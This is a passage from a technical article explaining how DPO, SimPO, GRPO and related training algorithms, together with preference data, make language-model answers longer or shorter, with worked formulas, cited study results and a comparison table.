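The preferred answer must also score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Dividing by length matters because a sum of log-probabilities falls with every token. If each token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 300-token answer scores −300. If the labeller preferred the longer answer, the model would have to raise that answer's average token probability from 37% to above about 72% to give it the higher sum, and text that predictable is often repetitive.

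Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division. Mistral 7B then produced long, repetitive passages, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Answers grew in three of four comparisons, by 22% to 26%, and shrank by 6% in the other. *REFA* (2024) starts from the same sum and predicts the opposite, that training will favour short answers because they have higher probabilities. The same advantage can also lead to longer answers, because when the preferred answer is the longer one, training has to overcome that advantage and can overcorrect.

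DPO has less of this problem than SimPO without the division, because it compares each token with the reference model, which also gives long answers low probabilities. The rank correlation between answer length and average token log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. So the division mainly corrects a problem caused by dropping the reference model.

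Averaging log-probability over an answer's tokens also introduces a distortion, because adding predictable words raises the average even if they are useless. If 100 tokens average −1 and a writer adds 50 stock tokens at −0.1 each, the sum falls from −100 to −105 while the average rises from −1 to −0.7. Each token in a short answer also has more weight in the average than each token in a long one.

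In practice, dividing by length doesn't reliably make answers short. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of Meng and colleagues' four settings, by up to 26%. But when Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on the Anthropic dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens and DPO's averaged 250. Where the preferred reply was "I'll give you the links.", SimPO's was just "Sure!". Developers can also keep the reference model and divide DPO's log-ratios by length, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does.

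### GRPO and long wrong answers

Many reasoning models are trained with GRPO, which scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. Responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained without example answers. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a flaw in GRPO's formula may account for part of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign of deepening thought.

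GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. Let R_i be the reward of answer i, R̄ the group's average, s the standard deviation of the rewards and |o_i| the answer's length. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update, every token in the answer gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s\,|o_i|}$$

If a wrong answer has a total penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token answer and 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers much more strongly than long ones, so a model that can't solve a problem learns to write long wrong answers. Among correct answers, training favors short ones because they get a larger reward per token.

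Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, replaces the length with a constant C, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops s, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong:

$$w_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{C}$$

In a group with two correct answers of 200 tokens each and six wrong answers of 800 tokens each, GRPO gives a token in a correct answer 12 times the weight of a token in a wrong one. Dr. GRPO gives it only 3 times the weight, so relative to correct answers, it penalizes each token of the long wrong answers four times as strongly as GRPO does.

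The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Once progress slowed, they kept growing under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. A comparison on a Llama model gave a similar result. Some of the growth therefore still occurs with Dr. GRPO's correction and presumably reflects useful work, while the rest looks like an artefact of GRPO.

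Later studies agree on the formula but disagree on how much it matters. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the critique and adds that the correction makes updates noisier. In an early comparison, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than from right answers alone. This fits Liu and colleagues' account of where the growth starts, although adding wrong answers changes other things besides the division.

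*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes the size of the effect, arguing that the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance in each GRPO update. The weights before division sum to zero in every group, so if right and wrong answers have similar lengths, the pull towards short successes offsets the push towards long failures. In GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for each answer as a whole, good answers dominate the update and the same division makes responses shorter.

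Measured effects early in training are small. In *R²PO* (2026), the average length of correct answers to 100 school mathematics problems stayed at 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while that of wrong answers rose from 281 to 295. Liu and colleagues predict a change in this direction, but the number of wrong answers must be limited, so a 5% increase could be chance. Wrong answers were already a third longer than correct ones before GRPO began, so the algorithm may be responsible for only some of the gap that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports after GRPO.

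### From reasoning to visible answers

All of these GRPO results concern worked solutions to problems with checkable answers, where most of the text is reasoning. But the formula doesn't depend on the task, so if developers use GRPO with a reward model for ordinary chat, a long, below-average reply will still get a smaller penalty per token than a short one. A reward model's scores usually depend on length too, and this could easily outweigh the effect of the formula, whether the scores favor long replies or short ones.

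When a model reasons before it replies, GRPO divides by the combined length of the reasoning and the reply. After 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each token in a two-sentence reply therefore carries very little weight, and adding another paragraph hardly changes the divisor. The flaw encourages long reasoning but gives almost no incentive to pad the reply. This fits YapBench's results, where turning reasoning on barely changed the excess length of visible replies from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

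The way programmers implement PPO may matter more for chat. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Some of the lengthening that researchers have blamed on reward models could therefore come from this division, though nobody has measured how much.

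### Separating data, reward and algorithm

The training data largely determines whether answers get longer or shorter. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the preferred answers followed a short template, and DPO cut the model's outputs from 28 words to 15. SamPO cut them to 2 words, so neither algorithm always lengthens answers. Modern training sets can also have a much larger length imbalance than human votes do, because developers often pair a strong model's answers with a weak one's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-4B as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, typically by about 510 characters.

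Training can make answers longer without a separate reward model, but using one can add to the effect. Singhal and colleagues tested PPO and DPO, which uses no separate reward model, on the same three sets of preferences. DPO lengthened answers from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, while PPO lengthened them to 230, 257 and 94. Lu and colleagues argue that summing over tokens is a drawback unique to DPO, since a reward model gives the whole answer one score. If that drawback were the main cause of verbosity, DPO should have lengthened answers more than PPO did. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two methods may have moved the model different distances from its starting point.

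Researchers have to keep the starting model and the data fixed to isolate the algorithm's effect. Meng and colleagues did this for nine methods, and *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares methods similarly, using two starting models. The table shows the second study's average response lengths on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. CPO sums log-probabilities without a reference model and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

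| Training | Tokens, from a fine-tuned model | Tokens, from a finished chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,254 | 580 |
| CPO | 1,588 | 631 |
| DPO | 921 | 533 |
| SimPO | 796 | 505 |
| DPO with a length term | 731 | 524 |
| KTO | 516 | 535 |

Answer length varied threefold between algorithms when training started from the first model, and much less when it started from the second. Lu and colleagues also found little change in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose answers averaged 421 tokens before DPO and 422 afterwards. CPO also produced the longest answers on Arena-Hard in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings, so it is the best candidate for an algorithm that lengthens answers by itself. DPO shortened answers from both models in the table, so its formula does not always change length in the same direction.

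Ferrara and colleagues compared length with Markdown use in the same data, a set of comparisons by 227 annotators. Annotators favoured answers at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative about as strongly as they favoured Markdown. DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers but barely changed how often it used Markdown. This suggests that length is easier to amplify, though the two measures are hard to compare. If the model is equally likely to stop at every step, cutting that probability by a quarter is enough to add 96 tokens. A shift of similar size in the odds of using Markdown would raise its rate from 58% to 65%, and the measured rate is too uncertain to rule out such a rise.

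The paper's own method, BA-DPO, adds a parameter to the loss to account for the annotators' shared preference for long answers. This removed about half of the added length. The other half could come from better content, smaller differences in length that the parameter doesn't capture, or the training algorithm itself.

A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model with several algorithms, once on pairs balanced by length and once on the same pairs with random labels. Any consistent lengthening under random labels would have to come from the algorithm or its software. The experiment would not show how much of the lengthening under real labels is unjustified. Ferrara and colleagues proved that preference votes alone can't distinguish a feature that improves answers from one that every annotator wrongly favours, because both produce the same choices. Someone would have to judge separately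 whether the extra length made the answers better.
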